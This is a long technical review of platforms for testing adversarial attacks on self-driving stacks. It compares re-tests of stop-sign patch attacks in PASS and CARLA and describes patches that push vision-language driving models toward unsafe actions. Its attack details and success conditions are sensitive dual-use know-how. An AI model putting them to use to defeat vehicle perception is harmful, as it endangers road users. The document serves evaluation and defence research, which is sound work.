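The query budget is how many times the attacker may try a pattern on a model and see the result. Without this limit, a pattern that took a million attempts could be ranked alongside one that took a hundred. The ban on trials in the test scenarios serves the same purpose as the Leaderboard's secret routes. Random seeds are numbers that fix a program's random choices, so another team can create the same pattern and repeat the same runs as far as the simulator allows.

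The controls separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from two simpler explanations. If the car sometimes runs an unpatched stop sign, the stack has a fault that occurs without an attack. The random pattern shows how often covering the sign is enough to cause a failure. Suppose the car crosses the line in 70 percent of runs with the adversarial patch, 60 percent with the random pattern and none with the unpatched sign. The patch works, but most of its effect could come from hiding the red surface and the lettering, because the computed pattern added only 10 percentage points over the random one.

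With three signs, five speeds and ten runs per combination, this record requires 150 runs. Shen and colleagues' full set of 45 combinations of speed, light and weather would require 1,350. A platform with shared computing could reasonably do that many, though a small group might struggle to. Ten runs per combination is already few, so reducing that number isn't a good way to save computing. If the runs are independent, a car that never crosses the line in ten runs could still have a true crossing rate of up to about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

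Later users can compare their results with the expected result. If they use the same record and get a different result, either the record is incomplete or the platform has changed.

### When a plugin is not enough

A new attack needs only a plugin if an existing interface can reproduce its effect. For example, electromagnetic interference reaches a LiDAR by a different physical route from a laser, but both make false points appear in the same data, so a contributor can use the existing sensor interface and add a new capability model.

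The platform needs a new interface when an attack acts on something that users can't access. Shen and colleagues suggest that researchers study the link through which a remote operator takes control of a stranded vehicle. PASS's six modules don't include a remote operator, so someone would have to build that link before anyone could attack it. The need is less obvious for some camera attacks. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a flickering laser can affect some rows and miss others. If the bridge carries only finished frames, a contributor can paint stripes onto them but can't use the exposure timing to calculate where the stripes should fall. Better timing data from the simulator would solve this.

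A new interface can alter old results even when nobody uses it. Adding one can mean changing the simulator and the bridge, as it did for PASS, and this could slightly delay every sensor message. At 20 frames a second, a one-frame delay is 50 milliseconds, and a car at 30 mph travels about 67 centimetres in that time. A car that previously stopped just before the line could then cross it and commit a violation.

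Maintainers should rerun the unattacked scenarios and a few older attacks on both the old and new versions. If the results agree within a stated margin, the old scores can stay in the same table as the new ones. If they don't, the new version needs its own table, as with the separate scores for CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 and 2.1.

Scores for defences need more care, since a new attack or a stronger capability model can make them outdated even if the software has not changed. If a defence stopped every LiDAR attack of up to 200 points in 2020, that result is still valid, but it is weak evidence about an attacker with 6,000 points. A table that labelled the defence "robust" without giving the 200-point limit would mislead readers.

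### Isolation of submitted code

Plugins are programs, so a platform that accepts them from strangers has to protect its results as well as its computers. If a LiDAR plugin can also write to the stack's memory, a programming error could disable the brakes, and the platform would record a successful LiDAR attack. A dishonest contributor could do the same on purpose, or change the collision count directly. Files left over from one run could also affect the next, making an attack's score depend on which attack ran before it.

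The ordinary security risks are serious too. A malicious plugin could copy another team's private model or use the platform's network connection to attack other computers. Cyber-layer submissions may contain models that someone has tampered with, and files in some common model formats can run hidden code when opened. On a platform connected to real vehicles, such as MetAdv, a faulty command could injure someone.

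Each submission should run in its own container or virtual machine, with no network access and a fresh start for every run. The platform should give the submission only the data that its threat model allows, and calculate the results outside the container or virtual machine. Where possible, the platform should avoid running a contributor's code. A printed stop-sign patch doesn't change during a test, so its contributor can submit the finished image. Only attacks that respond to events during the run, such as a false GPS signal that follows the car's movements, need to include a program.

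## How does a platform take in a new driving stack?

Researchers can add a driving stack to a platform in three ways. They can assemble one from replaceable parts, connect a complete stack such as Apollo through a bridge, or write a driving agent that follows a published interface, as teams do for the CARLA Leaderboard. The choice affects which attacks appear to work, because each method includes different parts of the software between the camera and the wheels.

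### A pipeline of replaceable parts

PASS includes a modular pipeline of this kind. For their stop-sign tests, Shen and colleagues combined a detector, a tracker, an optional fusion step, a planner and a controller. To reproduce the tests, a second team would have to copy the settings of every part. For example, the tracker starts to follow a sign only after the detector has found it in four frames. Everything up to planning runs 20 times a second, and control runs 100 times a second.

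Settings that have nothing to do with vision matter too. The planner brakes at 3.4 m/s², so it starts to slow down when the distance to the sign falls to

d = v² / (2 · 3.4)

where v is the speed in metres per second. At 30 mph, d is about 26 metres. If another team chose a gentler 2 m/s², the car would start to brake about 45 metres away, where the sign fills much less of the image and a patch may affect the detector differently.

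The pipeline had three variants. One looked up the distance to the intersection in a detailed map, and another estimated it from the sign's apparent size. The third combined the camera's detections with the stop sign recorded in the map. At 10 mph, the altered ShapeShifter sign made the car cross the stop line with the first two variants but not the third. A report that named only the detector would therefore omit the difference that determined whether the attack worked.

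Assembling a stack from separate parts helps researchers find causes, because they can change one part and keep the rest. But nobody drives with the assembled stack, so a crash may reflect the choice of parts more than the behavior of real vehicles.

### A full stack through a bridge

Apollo, Autoware and openpilot come with their own trackers, planners and controllers. The PASS design allows for all three, and the 2022 prototype supported Apollo and Autoware. Apollo's modules exchange messages through software called CyberRT, while Autoware uses ROS (Robot Operating System). The bridge has to match the stack's message format and data rate.

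Small errors in converting data between a driving stack and a simulator can look like attacks. *PCLA-Bridge* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella, 2026) describes a tool that connects Leaderboard agents to other simulators, which may differ in which way an axis points or whether a positive steering value means left or right. In one of them, AlpaSim, a sign error made the vehicle's position inconsistent with the GPS signal supplied to the agent. The team found and corrected the error, but on an attack platform it could be mistaken for GPS spoofing.

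The platform also needs a rule for the timing of commands. In the Leaderboard's connection for ROS-based agents, the simulation by default waits for a command stamped with the current frame's time and ignores older ones, according to CARLA. A team can override this, but if the simulation doesn't wait, the same stack will drive worse on a slow computer because its commands will arrive late.

Openpilot raises a different problem because it assists a driver who must be ready to take over. A platform that tests it must specify whether a simulated driver intervenes and, if so, how quickly.

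In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argue that Apollo, Autoware and PASS are harder to start with than CARLA because users are expected to build their own vehicle systems and scenarios. This seems fair for Apollo and Autoware, which are full stacks, but it is less fair to the design of PASS, whose modular pipeline runs entirely in simulation. However, few outsiders can obtain the PASS code.

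### An agent written to the Leaderboard's interface

A CARLA Leaderboard agent is a program with a few standard functions. One lists the sensors the agent uses. Another receives the sensor data at each simulation step and returns values for steering, throttle and braking. The Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines two main tracks, SENSORS and MAP, of which only MAP includes a detailed map.

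The same rules forbid agents from using the simulator's own planners or its "ground truth", the exact data it holds about the scene. Attack tests need this ban too, because an agent that took its list of obstacles straight from the simulator would be immune to every patch.

| What to fix | Modular pipeline in PASS | Full stack through a bridge | Leaderboard 2.1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Camera model and position; any fusion source | Types, positions and settings that the stack expects | Up to 8 cameras, 2 LiDARs and 4 radars, plus GPS, motion sensor and speedometer, each within 3 metres of the vehicle's reference point on every axis |
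| Maps | None, distances only, or distances and signs | Map of the simulated road in the stack's format | None in SENSORS; OpenDRIVE file in MAP |
| Message formats | Object lists passed between the parts | CyberRT or ROS, with exact versions | Data arrays in, control values out; ROS also possible |
| Timing | 20 Hz up to planning, 100 Hz for control | Rate of each module; whether the simulator waits | One action per simulation step |
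| Model weights | Detector file and confidence threshold | All models from one release | Weights file, including the training seed |
| Controller settings | Braking rate and settings for steering and speed | Calibration for the simulated vehicle | Controller settings and any rules that override the model |

Standard functions don't make the agents easy to reuse, because the Leaderboard's code also places the sensors, converts the route and controls the clock, as Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2025) explain in *PCLA*. Unless researchers change that code, they can set the number of other vehicles but not where each one starts. PCLA handles these tasks and returns the agent's next action, which researchers can apply to a car in their own scenario.

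The first release contained nine agents with 17 training seeds between them. Networks trained from different seeds have different weights, so a patch computed for one may fail on another. Identifying the target therefore requires the seed as well as the agent's name.

Differences between simulator versions also cause problems. CARLA Leaderboard's *Get started with Leaderboard 1.0* tells users to install CARLA 0.9.10.1, and the public service no longer accepts entries for that Leaderboard, according to CARLA Leaderboard's *Submitting an agent to Leaderboard 1.0*. PCLA lets researchers move its agents to a newer CARLA version, but the agents may then receive images that differ slightly from their training images, so researchers need to retest them without an attack rather than rely on old results.

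### Three unmodified agents and two kinds of patch

Wong and colleagues used Leaderboard 1.0 to test whether patches that mislead a model also change how a complete agent drives. They ran three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, with the submitted code, weights and settings unchanged. All three rely on cameras and use no LiDAR. Each agent drove a straight road and a right turn in Town 2, one of CARLA's built-in maps. With no patch present, none of them committed an infraction in either scenario.

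Under the threat model, the attacker had the weights of the model that processes the camera images but no access to the rest of the agent. The attacker could place a printed patch in a public location but could not change it afterwards or alter the GPS and LiDAR data. To compute the patches, the team recorded each agent's camera images at the location, five times on the straight road and eight times at the turn.

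One set of patches was meant to stop the car on the straight road. For TCP, the team compared four conditions: no patch, a patch of random noise, a patch computed without correction for lighting, and a patch computed with it. Only the patch with the correction stopped the car, and it did so in all three runs. Patches with the correction also stopped the car when NEAT and Rails were driving, and none of the stopped cars completed the route.

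The team designed the steering patches to send the car left into the opposing lane on the straight road and to make it continue straight ahead at the turn. They tested these patches only on TCP and NEAT. Both agents use a model to predict waypoints, the points that the car should pass through next, and then calculate an aim angle from them. The patches changed this angle, but the steering commands stayed close to normal and the car kept to its lane.

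Two later parts of each agent explain the difference. One is a rule that compares the aim angle with the direction of the next GPS target on the route. In simplified form,

θ_used = θ_model if |θ_model − θ_GPS| ≤ limit, and θ_GPS otherwise

so an aim angle that departs too far from the route has no effect. The other is a PID controller, which turns the angle into a steering command:

u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫e(t)dt + K_d · de(t)/dt

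Here e is the difference between the car's heading and its target heading. The three constants weight the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patches caused a lane infraction. On NEAT, the patches failed even with the rules off, which the team attributes to the controller. But the controller can't block every change to the predicted angle, because the car left its lane when the researchers replaced NEAT's angle with a constant value and left the rules off. With the rules on, the car stayed in its lane. The patch probably changed the angle too little or too briefly, while the constant value kept pushing the car in one direction.

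The team also analysed the Leaderboard's routes and estimated that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible at 30 percent or more of the locations in Town 2. At the remaining locations, the controller or the scene could still prevent the attacks.

The contrast between stopping and steering makes sense, since the GPS rules described in the study correct the car's direction but don't make it keep moving. Rails would have been an informative third case for steering because it outputs driving commands directly and takes no GPS targets as input, so it can't have the same rule.

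The patch's material makes the stopping result less secure than it looks. CARLA's daylight bleached the patches' colours, and the team eventually disabled lighting effects on them by using an "unlit" material that gives off its own colour. Shadows and low sun would not change such a patch, which makes it more like a screen lying on the road than a printed sheet. To correct for lighting, the team varied colour and brightness slightly while computing the patch, but this doesn't replace a test with realistic light.

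The patches were also large, covering at least 4 square metres. Their size and resolution differed between agents and attacks, so the results can't be used to rank the three agents by robustness. Two locations in one town are a small sample, and the agents, from 2021 and 2022, predate the LiDAR and camera combinations that many later entries use. The attacker also didn't know the GPS rule. An attacker who did could try an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, that keeps the angle just inside the limit.

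None of this weakens the main finding about steering. One clear example is enough to support it, and the cars still drove correctly when the models gave the wrong answer.

### Entry tests for a stack

A platform should take in a driving stack whole, with the code, weights, settings and override rules that its developers chose. The stack that the TCP team submitted resisted a steering attack, but a platform that had accepted only TCP's neural network and supplied its own simple controller would probably have reported that the attack succeeded.

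Tests on recorded video can't show this difference. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) added a barely visible pattern to driving videos and changed one model's predicted steering by an average of 29 degrees. The error is large, but the test was not closed-loop, and no later rule could correct it.

An unmodified stack may still be poorly designed. Wong and colleagues point to earlier work in which GPS rules caused mistakes in ordinary driving, so a rule that blocks an attack may cause problems elsewhere. Researchers should be free to switch such rules off to find out why an attack fails, but the results should list the altered version under its own name because it is a different stack.

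Leaving the agent's code unchanged also doesn't guarantee that it will behave the same way. *PCLA-Bridge* fills in zeros when a simulator supplies no LiDAR data, which turns an agent with LiDAR into a camera-only one. For AlpaSim, the tool converts steering and pedal values into a short path, which AlpaSim's own controller follows. This is reasonable for a portability test, but in an attack test a different controller could change the outcome, as it might have done for NEAT.

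The stack must then pass each scenario without an attack, so that its existing failures aren't mistaken for effects of the attack. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues ran eight Leaderboard agents in three other simulators, with two scenes in each. All eight ran, which the team counts as success for the tool, but some hardly moved. SimLingo covered 130 metres in one MetaDrive scene, but 0 and 11 metres in the two scenes of AWSIM, a simulator built for Autoware, where NEAT covered 0 and 9 metres. If the AWSIM scenes had included a road patch meant to make the car stop, the patch would have seemed to work on either agent.

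Before a team can submit an agent to the main tracks of CARLA Leaderboard 2.1, the agent must reach a minimum driving score on an easy route through an unfamiliar map. An attack platform could use a similar entry test to catch faulty installations, such as one that swaps left and right steering. It would still need to run the agent without the attack in the exact scenarios used for the attack, because an agent can handle an easy route and still fail at a particular junction.

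Ten runs are too few to rule out an occasional fault in the stack or to prove an attack harmless. Once testing begins, the platform should keep running clean scenarios alongside the attacked ones and publish both failure rates. It should also list the scenarios it dropped because the stack couldn't drive them. Without that list, a poor stack tested only on easy roads might look robust.

### Closed commercial stacks

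Most of these checks assume that researchers can see the software. A manufacturer may be willing to provide a sealed program that accepts sensor data and returns commands, much as Leaderboard teams submit a packaged agent. Outsiders could then measure collisions and run clean scenarios, but they couldn't switch off a rule to explain a result or confirm that the cars on sale run the same program.

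Another option is to test the vehicle itself. The MetAdv platform of Liu and colleagues supports software-in-the-loop, hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop tests. These generally connect the simulation to the driving software alone, to the computer that runs it in the car, or to the whole car. With a whole car, researchers can test the real controllers and override rules without needing the code. But the maker can update the software, so researchers should report the software version and test date with each result. Even then, a later team may be unable to restore that version.

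Attacks are also harder to compare when the stack is closed. The Carnegie Mellon patches needed the model's weights, which a manufacturer would rarely release. Researchers can compute a patch on an open model and try it on the closed stack, but a failure shows only that this patch didn't transfer. A stronger test would let them query the closed stack many times, up to an agreed limit. Otherwise, a closed stack may appear safer than an open one only because attackers had less information about it.

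### Stacks built on language models

Some newer stacks use vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. For *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) chose three from more than 20 such stacks: Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. They required each stack to have public code and use only camera input, and the set to cover a range of designs. They excluded DriveGPT4 and two others because they had no public implementation, and LMDrive because it also uses LiDAR.

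The Clemson University team placed patches in CARLA on a bus shelter near a pedestrian crossing and on a billboard beside a highway. The attacker could see the models' outputs but not their internals. The paper gives a budget of about 6,000 queries per patch, but it also describes testing each candidate patch in five slightly altered versions, so the actual number of model calls may be closer to 30,000. A platform with a query limit would have to define which of these numbers the limit applies to.

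The patches made the models recommend the chosen unsafe action in 73.5 to 76.0 percent of frames, depending on the model. Without a patch, the rate of inappropriate recommendations was 3.8 to 6.3 percent. The failures lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive sampled frames on average, or three to four seconds at two frames a second, which is long enough to defeat a filter that requires the same result across several frames.

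The paper doesn't report collisions or driving scores, even though the team describes its experiments as closed-loop. Fernandez and colleagues have shown that the models give dangerous advice for several seconds at a time, which is a serious weakness, but not what a car would do with that advice. The models in TCP and NEAT were also misled, but later modules kept the car in its lane.

If a driving stack outputs text, the platform has to record and hold constant three more things: the prompt, any randomness in how the model chooses words, and the method that turns a sentence such as "slow down for the crossing" into a braking command. LeapVAD also draws on a memory of earlier examples, so the platform should restore the same copy of that memory before every run.

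Scoring the text can introduce its own errors. The Clemson team searched a model's description for words such as "pedestrian" and "crossing" to measure whether the model had detected a pedestrian. A simple search of this kind would also count "no pedestrian is crossing" as a detection, which would make the attack look weaker than it was.

Response delay may be the most important new setting. At 85 km/h, the speed in the billboard test, a car travels almost 24 metres in a second. If the simulation pauses for every answer, a language model that takes a second to respond appears to respond instantly. A platform should measure the response time on stated hardware and apply that delay inside the simulation.

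However, a language-model-based stack doesn't always need special integration. SimLingo takes camera images and returns steering, throttle and braking through the standard Leaderboard interface, and the PCLA collection now includes it. Researchers could therefore repeat the Carnegie Mellon test on it with few changes, starting with the drive without a patch.

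## Do published attacks hold up when re-tested under common conditions?

Researchers have studied stop-sign attacks more than any other kind, and the PASS developers tested three of them under the same closed-loop conditions. The attacks misled the detectors about as well as originally reported, but they rarely made the car run the stop sign.

### Three stop-sign attacks on one platform

Shen and colleagues tested ShapeShifter, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), three attacks that each put a computed pattern on a stop sign to hide it from a particular object detector. In simulation, a car approached an intersection on a straight urban road at 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 mph, at sunrise, noon or sunset, and in sunny, cloudy or rainy weather, for a total of 45 settings. They used three variants of the driving stack and averaged ten runs per configuration.

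The component-level metrics were the number of frames in which the detector missed the sign and the highest share of misses in any 50 consecutive frames. The system-level metrics were whether the car stopped and whether it crossed the stop line.

| Attack | Detector | Misses in the best 50 consecutive frames | Stop-line violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Faster R-CNN | Close to 100% in all settings | Every run at 10 mph with two stack variants; none at 15 to 30 mph |
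| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 100% at 10 mph; about 50 to 91% at higher speeds | None |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 100% at 10 mph | None |

When ShapeShifter worked, the car didn't stop at all. The stack variant with the stop sign stored in its map stopped at every speed.

The published results include changes in light and weather only at 25 mph, where ShapeShifter failed even without them, so readers can't tell whether rain or a low sun would have made the attack fail at 10 mph.

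### Why the car still stopped

Shen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the tracker, which keeps the sign in memory until the detector has missed it 40 times in a row, or for two seconds. Until then the planner brakes as if the sign were visible, at its set rate of 3.4 m/s². If the tracker drops the sign while the car is braking, the planner speeds up again.

Suppose the detector last finds the sign when the car is 10 metres from the stop line. At 10 mph, or 4.47 m/s, the car needs

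4.47² / (2 · 3.4) ≈ 2.9 metres

to stop. It therefore drives the next 7.1 metres at full speed, which takes 1.58 seconds, and brakes for the remaining 0.42 seconds of the tracker's memory. Its speed is then

4.47 − 3.4 · 0.42 ≈ 3.0 m/s

or almost 7 mph, and it is 1.4 metres from the line. The tracker drops the sign and the car accelerates across.

At 30 mph, the car starts to brake 26.4 metres from the line. By the 10-metre point it has slowed to 8.2 m/s, and two seconds later it is moving at 1.4 m/s with 0.3 metres to go. The same calculation for all five speeds gives:

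| Approach speed | Braking starts | Speed when the tracker drops the sign | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.9 m | 6.8 mph | 1.4 m |
| 15 mph | 6.6 m | 3.6 mph | 0.4 m |
| 20 mph | 11.8 m | 3.2 mph | 0.3 m |
| 25 mph | 18.4 m | 3.2 mph | 0.3 m |
| 30 mph | 26.4 m | 3.2 mph | 0.3 m |

In this example the car would cross the line at every speed, although from 15 mph upwards it would have almost stopped when the tracker dropped the sign. If the detector last found the sign 6.5 metres from the line instead of 10, the car would stop in time at 15 to 30 mph, but at 10 mph it would still be rolling when the tracker dropped the sign. This matches the published pattern, but a slightly shorter tracker memory or a last detection slightly farther from the line could let the attack succeed at higher speeds too.

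The timing of the misses also matters. At 10 mph, RP2 caused 50 misses in a row, more than the 40 needed to erase the sign from memory, yet the car stopped every time. The detector still found the sign in about half the frames within 20 metres. At that speed the car moves only 22 centimetres between frames, so it had many chances to collect the four detections needed to start a new track. Shen and colleagues don't report when the 50 misses occurred, but they were probably too early to prevent the stop, or came after the car had stopped.

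### The attack that the PASS team could not rebuild

Shen and colleagues write in their main text that they "reproduced 3 representative designs", which is accurate for two of the three. They generated the ShapeShifter sign with its developers' code, and it worked at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, compared with 11 in the original paper. They wrote their own version of RP2, which made the detector miss the sign in 66.4 percent of frames, compared with the published 63.5 percent.

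The team reports in an appendix that it couldn't match SIB's published strength, and calls this a "failed reproduction" on the PASS project page. The PASS test of SIB therefore used an ordinary sign instead of an altered one, and the detector was made to miss it at random, at the published rates.

This substitution tests whether this driving stack would still stop, assuming the published rates are right. It can't confirm those rates, because it uses them as input. It also covers fewer conditions than the other two tests, because without an altered sign the 45 settings shrink to five speeds.

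Random sampling may also make the attack look weaker than it is. The highest published rate was 94 percent. If each miss is independent of the last, the chance of 40 in a row is

0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 0.08

so even at its best distance the attack would rarely outlast the tracker. Real misses tend to cluster, which would improve its chances. On the other hand, the 100 percent reported for the best 50 frames is hard to explain with independent misses at these rates. Those frames may have come from outside the 5 to 25 metres that the published rates cover.

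### A second study from an overlapping team

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo et al., 2023) addresses the same problem. Four of its five authors, Ningfei Wang, Yunpeng Luo, Takami Sato and Qi Alfred Chen, also worked on PASS, and both studies used the SVL simulator and a similar tracker. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

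The 2023 study tested RP2, SIB and an attack named FTE (from the title *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*). None of the developers could supply code, so the team rebuilt RP2 and FTE. SIB's developers shared images of their altered signs, which the PASS test had lacked. The team printed the signs at full size, stood them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance bands, and made the simulated car's detector miss it at the same rates. The misses were random, as in the PASS test of SIB, but this time the team had measured the rates itself.

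No attack caused a stop-line violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs per speed. The filmed signs also cast doubt on the SIB success rates that PASS had borrowed. YOLOv3 detected the altered sign in every frame between 5 and 15 metres and in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20, whereas SIB's developers had reported successful attacks in 32 to 94 percent of frames from 5 to 25 metres. The sign's position, the printing or the exact version of the detector could explain some of the gap. PASS's system-level result for SIB probably still holds, because an attack weaker than the one it simulated would be even less likely to make the car run the sign.

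The component-level averages in the 2023 study overstate the effect of the attacks because they mostly reflect the sign's distance from the detector. Wang and colleagues give RP2 an average success rate of 71.2 percent, but that average includes distances at which the detector rarely or never finds an unaltered sign. Scoring an unaltered sign the same way, using their published detection rates, gives a "success" rate of 66.4 percent, so RP2 added less than five percentage points. For SIB on YOLOv3, the rate is 53.1 percent with the attack and 44.5 percent without it.

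### The redesigned attack

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier attacks failed because their developers had designed them for the wrong distances, treating every apparent size of the sign as equally common. From a car moving at constant speed, the sign appears small in most frames and large in only a few, and the number of frames at apparent size s is proportional to 1/s². Missed detections also matter only during part of the approach. Beyond a certain distance the detector can't find even an unaltered sign, and once the car is closer than its braking distance, it can no longer stop in time.

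The team redesigned RP2 and FTE around this stretch of road and named the method SysAdv. The original attacks had caused no violations in six combinations of attack, detector and speed. The redesigned ones caused them in 10 to 100 percent of runs:

| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% (after a further adjustment) | 80% | 100% |

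The average violation rate is just over 70 percent (43 of 60 runs), up from zero, so the paper's claim that the rate rises by "around 70%" refers to percentage points. This large increase suggests that the earlier attacks failed because of the particular patches used, not because a tracker makes a car safe.

The dashes need an explanation. Wang and colleagues write that they included only cases in which the car never ran an unaltered sign. But elsewhere in the paper they report that it ran no unaltered signs at any of the three speeds. The two statements can't both be right if the setup was the same, and which one is right affects which results enter the average.

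The zero violation rate for earlier attacks also depends on how hard the car brakes. The braking distances in the main test imply a deceleration of about 6 m/s². When the team used a gentler 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused violations in 50 percent of runs if the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames, and in 20 percent if it dropped the sign after six. They don't report how often the car ran an unaltered sign with these settings. Stopping from 35 mph at the gentler rate takes about 36 metres, so the car might sometimes have detected a normal sign too late as well.

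An earlier attack on pedestrian detection did better than the stop-sign attacks. In the same kind of test, about 47 percent of runs with the original adversarial T-shirt, which carries a pattern meant to hide its wearer, ended in a collision. SysAdv raised that to 82 percent. The paper's conclusion that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore holds only for the stop-sign attacks in the main test. However, a run with a pedestrian in ordinary clothes would be needed to show how many of the T-shirt collisions the pattern caused.

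### The search for an independent repeat

*AdROD* (2026), which presents a defence for object detectors, comes closest to repeating the SysAdv result. It put a SysAdv patch on a stop sign in CARLA, but used a different driving system, OpenCDA, to control the car and changed the patch's lightness to match its surroundings. This is a useful test of a related attack in a new setting, but a different result would not have contradicted Wang and colleagues, because both the patch and the driving system had changed.

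*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses PASS's stop-sign scenario and includes SIB for comparison. In that paper, an attack succeeds when the car stops in response to an altered sign. In the PASS study, an attack succeeded when the car failed to stop, so the two success rates measure opposite behaviour.

In *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an attacked stop sign made a simulated car drive past it. The car travelled at 85 km/h (53 mph) until the detector found a sign with enough confidence, then braked constantly. At PASS's braking rate, it would need about 82 metres to stop from that speed. The result doesn't conflict with the failed attacks in PASS at 15 to 30 mph, because the speed, attack and braking rule were different.

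None of these tests independently replicates the PASS or SysAdv results. The claim that most stop-sign attacks fail at the system level still rests mainly on work from one research group and one simulator.

### Missing details

Sometimes a re-test fails because the original paper doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the attack. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to rebuild GRAPHITE, an attack that computes patches for traffic signs. They had the paper and the public code, but they found some settings only in the code and had to repair several technical faults.

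The missing details had mainly slowed Hamon and Junklewitz down, and their finished version of GRAPHITE came close to the original. GRAPHITE's developers had reported an average success rate of 77.53 percent over a set of simulated changes, such as shifts in viewpoint and lighting, and the rebuilt attack reached 75.37 percent. But when Hamon and Junklewitz tested it on a different set of changes, the rate fell by more than 20 percentage points, to 54.97 percent.

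They had less success with printed patches. In a laboratory with a real stop sign, a small change in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked. They concluded that, despite having relevant expertise, they had not managed to build a dependable process for making robust physical patches in the limited time they had.

SIB is harder to judge. The PASS team had no code, so the failure could reflect an incomplete description, a mistake by the team or an overstated original result. Wang and colleagues later obtained the images and did not need to rebuild the attack, but the images still performed worse than published.

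### A changed setup

An attack that works as described can also fail a re-test because the test conditions differ. When Wang and colleagues copied the original outdoor setup for RP2, their version worked in 61.0 percent of frames within 30 feet (about 9 metres), close to the published 63.5 percent. Earlier researchers had driven the camera straight at the sign. When Wang and colleagues filmed from a normal lane, with the sign at the roadside, the rate between 5 and 10 metres was only 10.0 percent.

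An attack's effect also depends on the model it is tested on. SIB's developers designed its images for Faster R-CNN, but the images had almost no effect on the copy that Wang and colleagues used. Wang's team suspects that its copy had different trained weights.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* that even the ranking of attacks can change with the task. They tested several attacks on the model that openpilot uses to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. Auto-PGD, which refines its changes to an image over many steps, caused the largest errors, averaging 34 metres for vehicles within 20 metres. Random noise caused an average error of 0.3 metres.

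The order was reversed on a stop-sign detector based on YOLOv8, where a standard measure of detection accuracy was 95 percent under Auto-PGD but 70 percent under random noise. Auto-PGD, an optimised attack, may have been poorly configured for the task, or the noise may have been stronger. Either way, a ranking from one model and task shouldn't be applied to another without a new test. These were component-level tests, so they don't show how openpilot would have driven.

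### A claim that never covered the whole vehicle

RP2's developers measured missed detections, and the PASS team found a similar rate when it repeated that measurement. The car's success in stopping doesn't refute the original result, because RP2's developers had not tested whether the car would stop, although the motivation for such attacks usually includes dangerous driving. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, by contrast, scored its patches by the Leaderboard's driving metrics, such as lane infractions and route completion, so its results cover the whole simulated vehicle.

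A re-test can separate these causes if researchers change one thing at a time, first repeating the original measurement in the original setup, then moving to realistic conditions, and only then adding the rest of the driving stack. Wang and colleagues took all three steps with RP2. The attack passed the original test, lost most of its strength at close range when the sign stood at the roadside, and caused no violations in ten simulated runs at 25 mph. If a platform published only the last result, RP2's developers could not tell which change had defeated their attack.

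## Does the same simulated test give the same result twice?

Re-testing an attack in a simulator reveals little if the simulator itself changes the result. Researchers have found many flaky tests in CARLA, meaning tests that pass on one run and fail on another with nothing deliberately changed.

### Where the variation comes from

CARLA's game engine repeats a loop many times a second, in which it reads the commands, moves every object according to the laws of motion and draws the images. Game developers care more about speed than about exact repetition. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews where two runs of this loop can diverge.

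One reason the same simulated test can give different results is thread scheduling. The simulator's engine splits its work into threads, which can run at the same time, and the operating system decides which goes first. The order matters because computers round numbers. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Chance and colleagues point out that rounding alone doesn't make results vary, because the same calculation in the same order always produces the same error. But if the order changes, a car's position can change in its last digits.

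The length of the physics step can also vary. Many games set it to the time the previous frame took, so that the game runs at the same speed on any computer. Suppose a simulator moves a braking car through each step at the speed it had when the step began. The car then travels v·Δt/2 too far before it stops, where v is its initial speed and Δt is the length of the step. From 30 mph, the car overshoots by 34 centimetres at 20 steps a second and 67 centimetres at 10. A car that stops just short of a stop line on one computer could therefore cross it on a slower one.

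Collisions magnify small differences, probably because a slightly different point of contact sends a car off at a different angle. Graphics hardware also introduces differences because it runs many calculations in parallel and may load surface textures at different moments, so the stack receives slightly different images. When a detector's confidence in a stop sign is close to the threshold, these differences can change whether it detects the sign in a frame, and sometimes whether the tracker drops the sign.

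Other variation is deliberate. CARLA picks the models of surrounding vehicles at random and can vary their behaviour and the timing of traffic lights. In their experiments for *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) noticed that it also adds random noise to camera frames. Separately, the bridge may deliver a message late, so a braking command takes effect one step later than in the previous run. The stack may also make random choices, for instance when a language model picks its next word.

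Researchers' main controls are random seeds, a fixed time step, and synchronous running, in which the simulator waits for its client before each step.

| Source of variation | Control | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Thread scheduling | None of the three; spare computing capacity helps | Changes in the order of calculations |
| Variable time steps | Fixed time step | Nothing, if every part of the simulator uses it |
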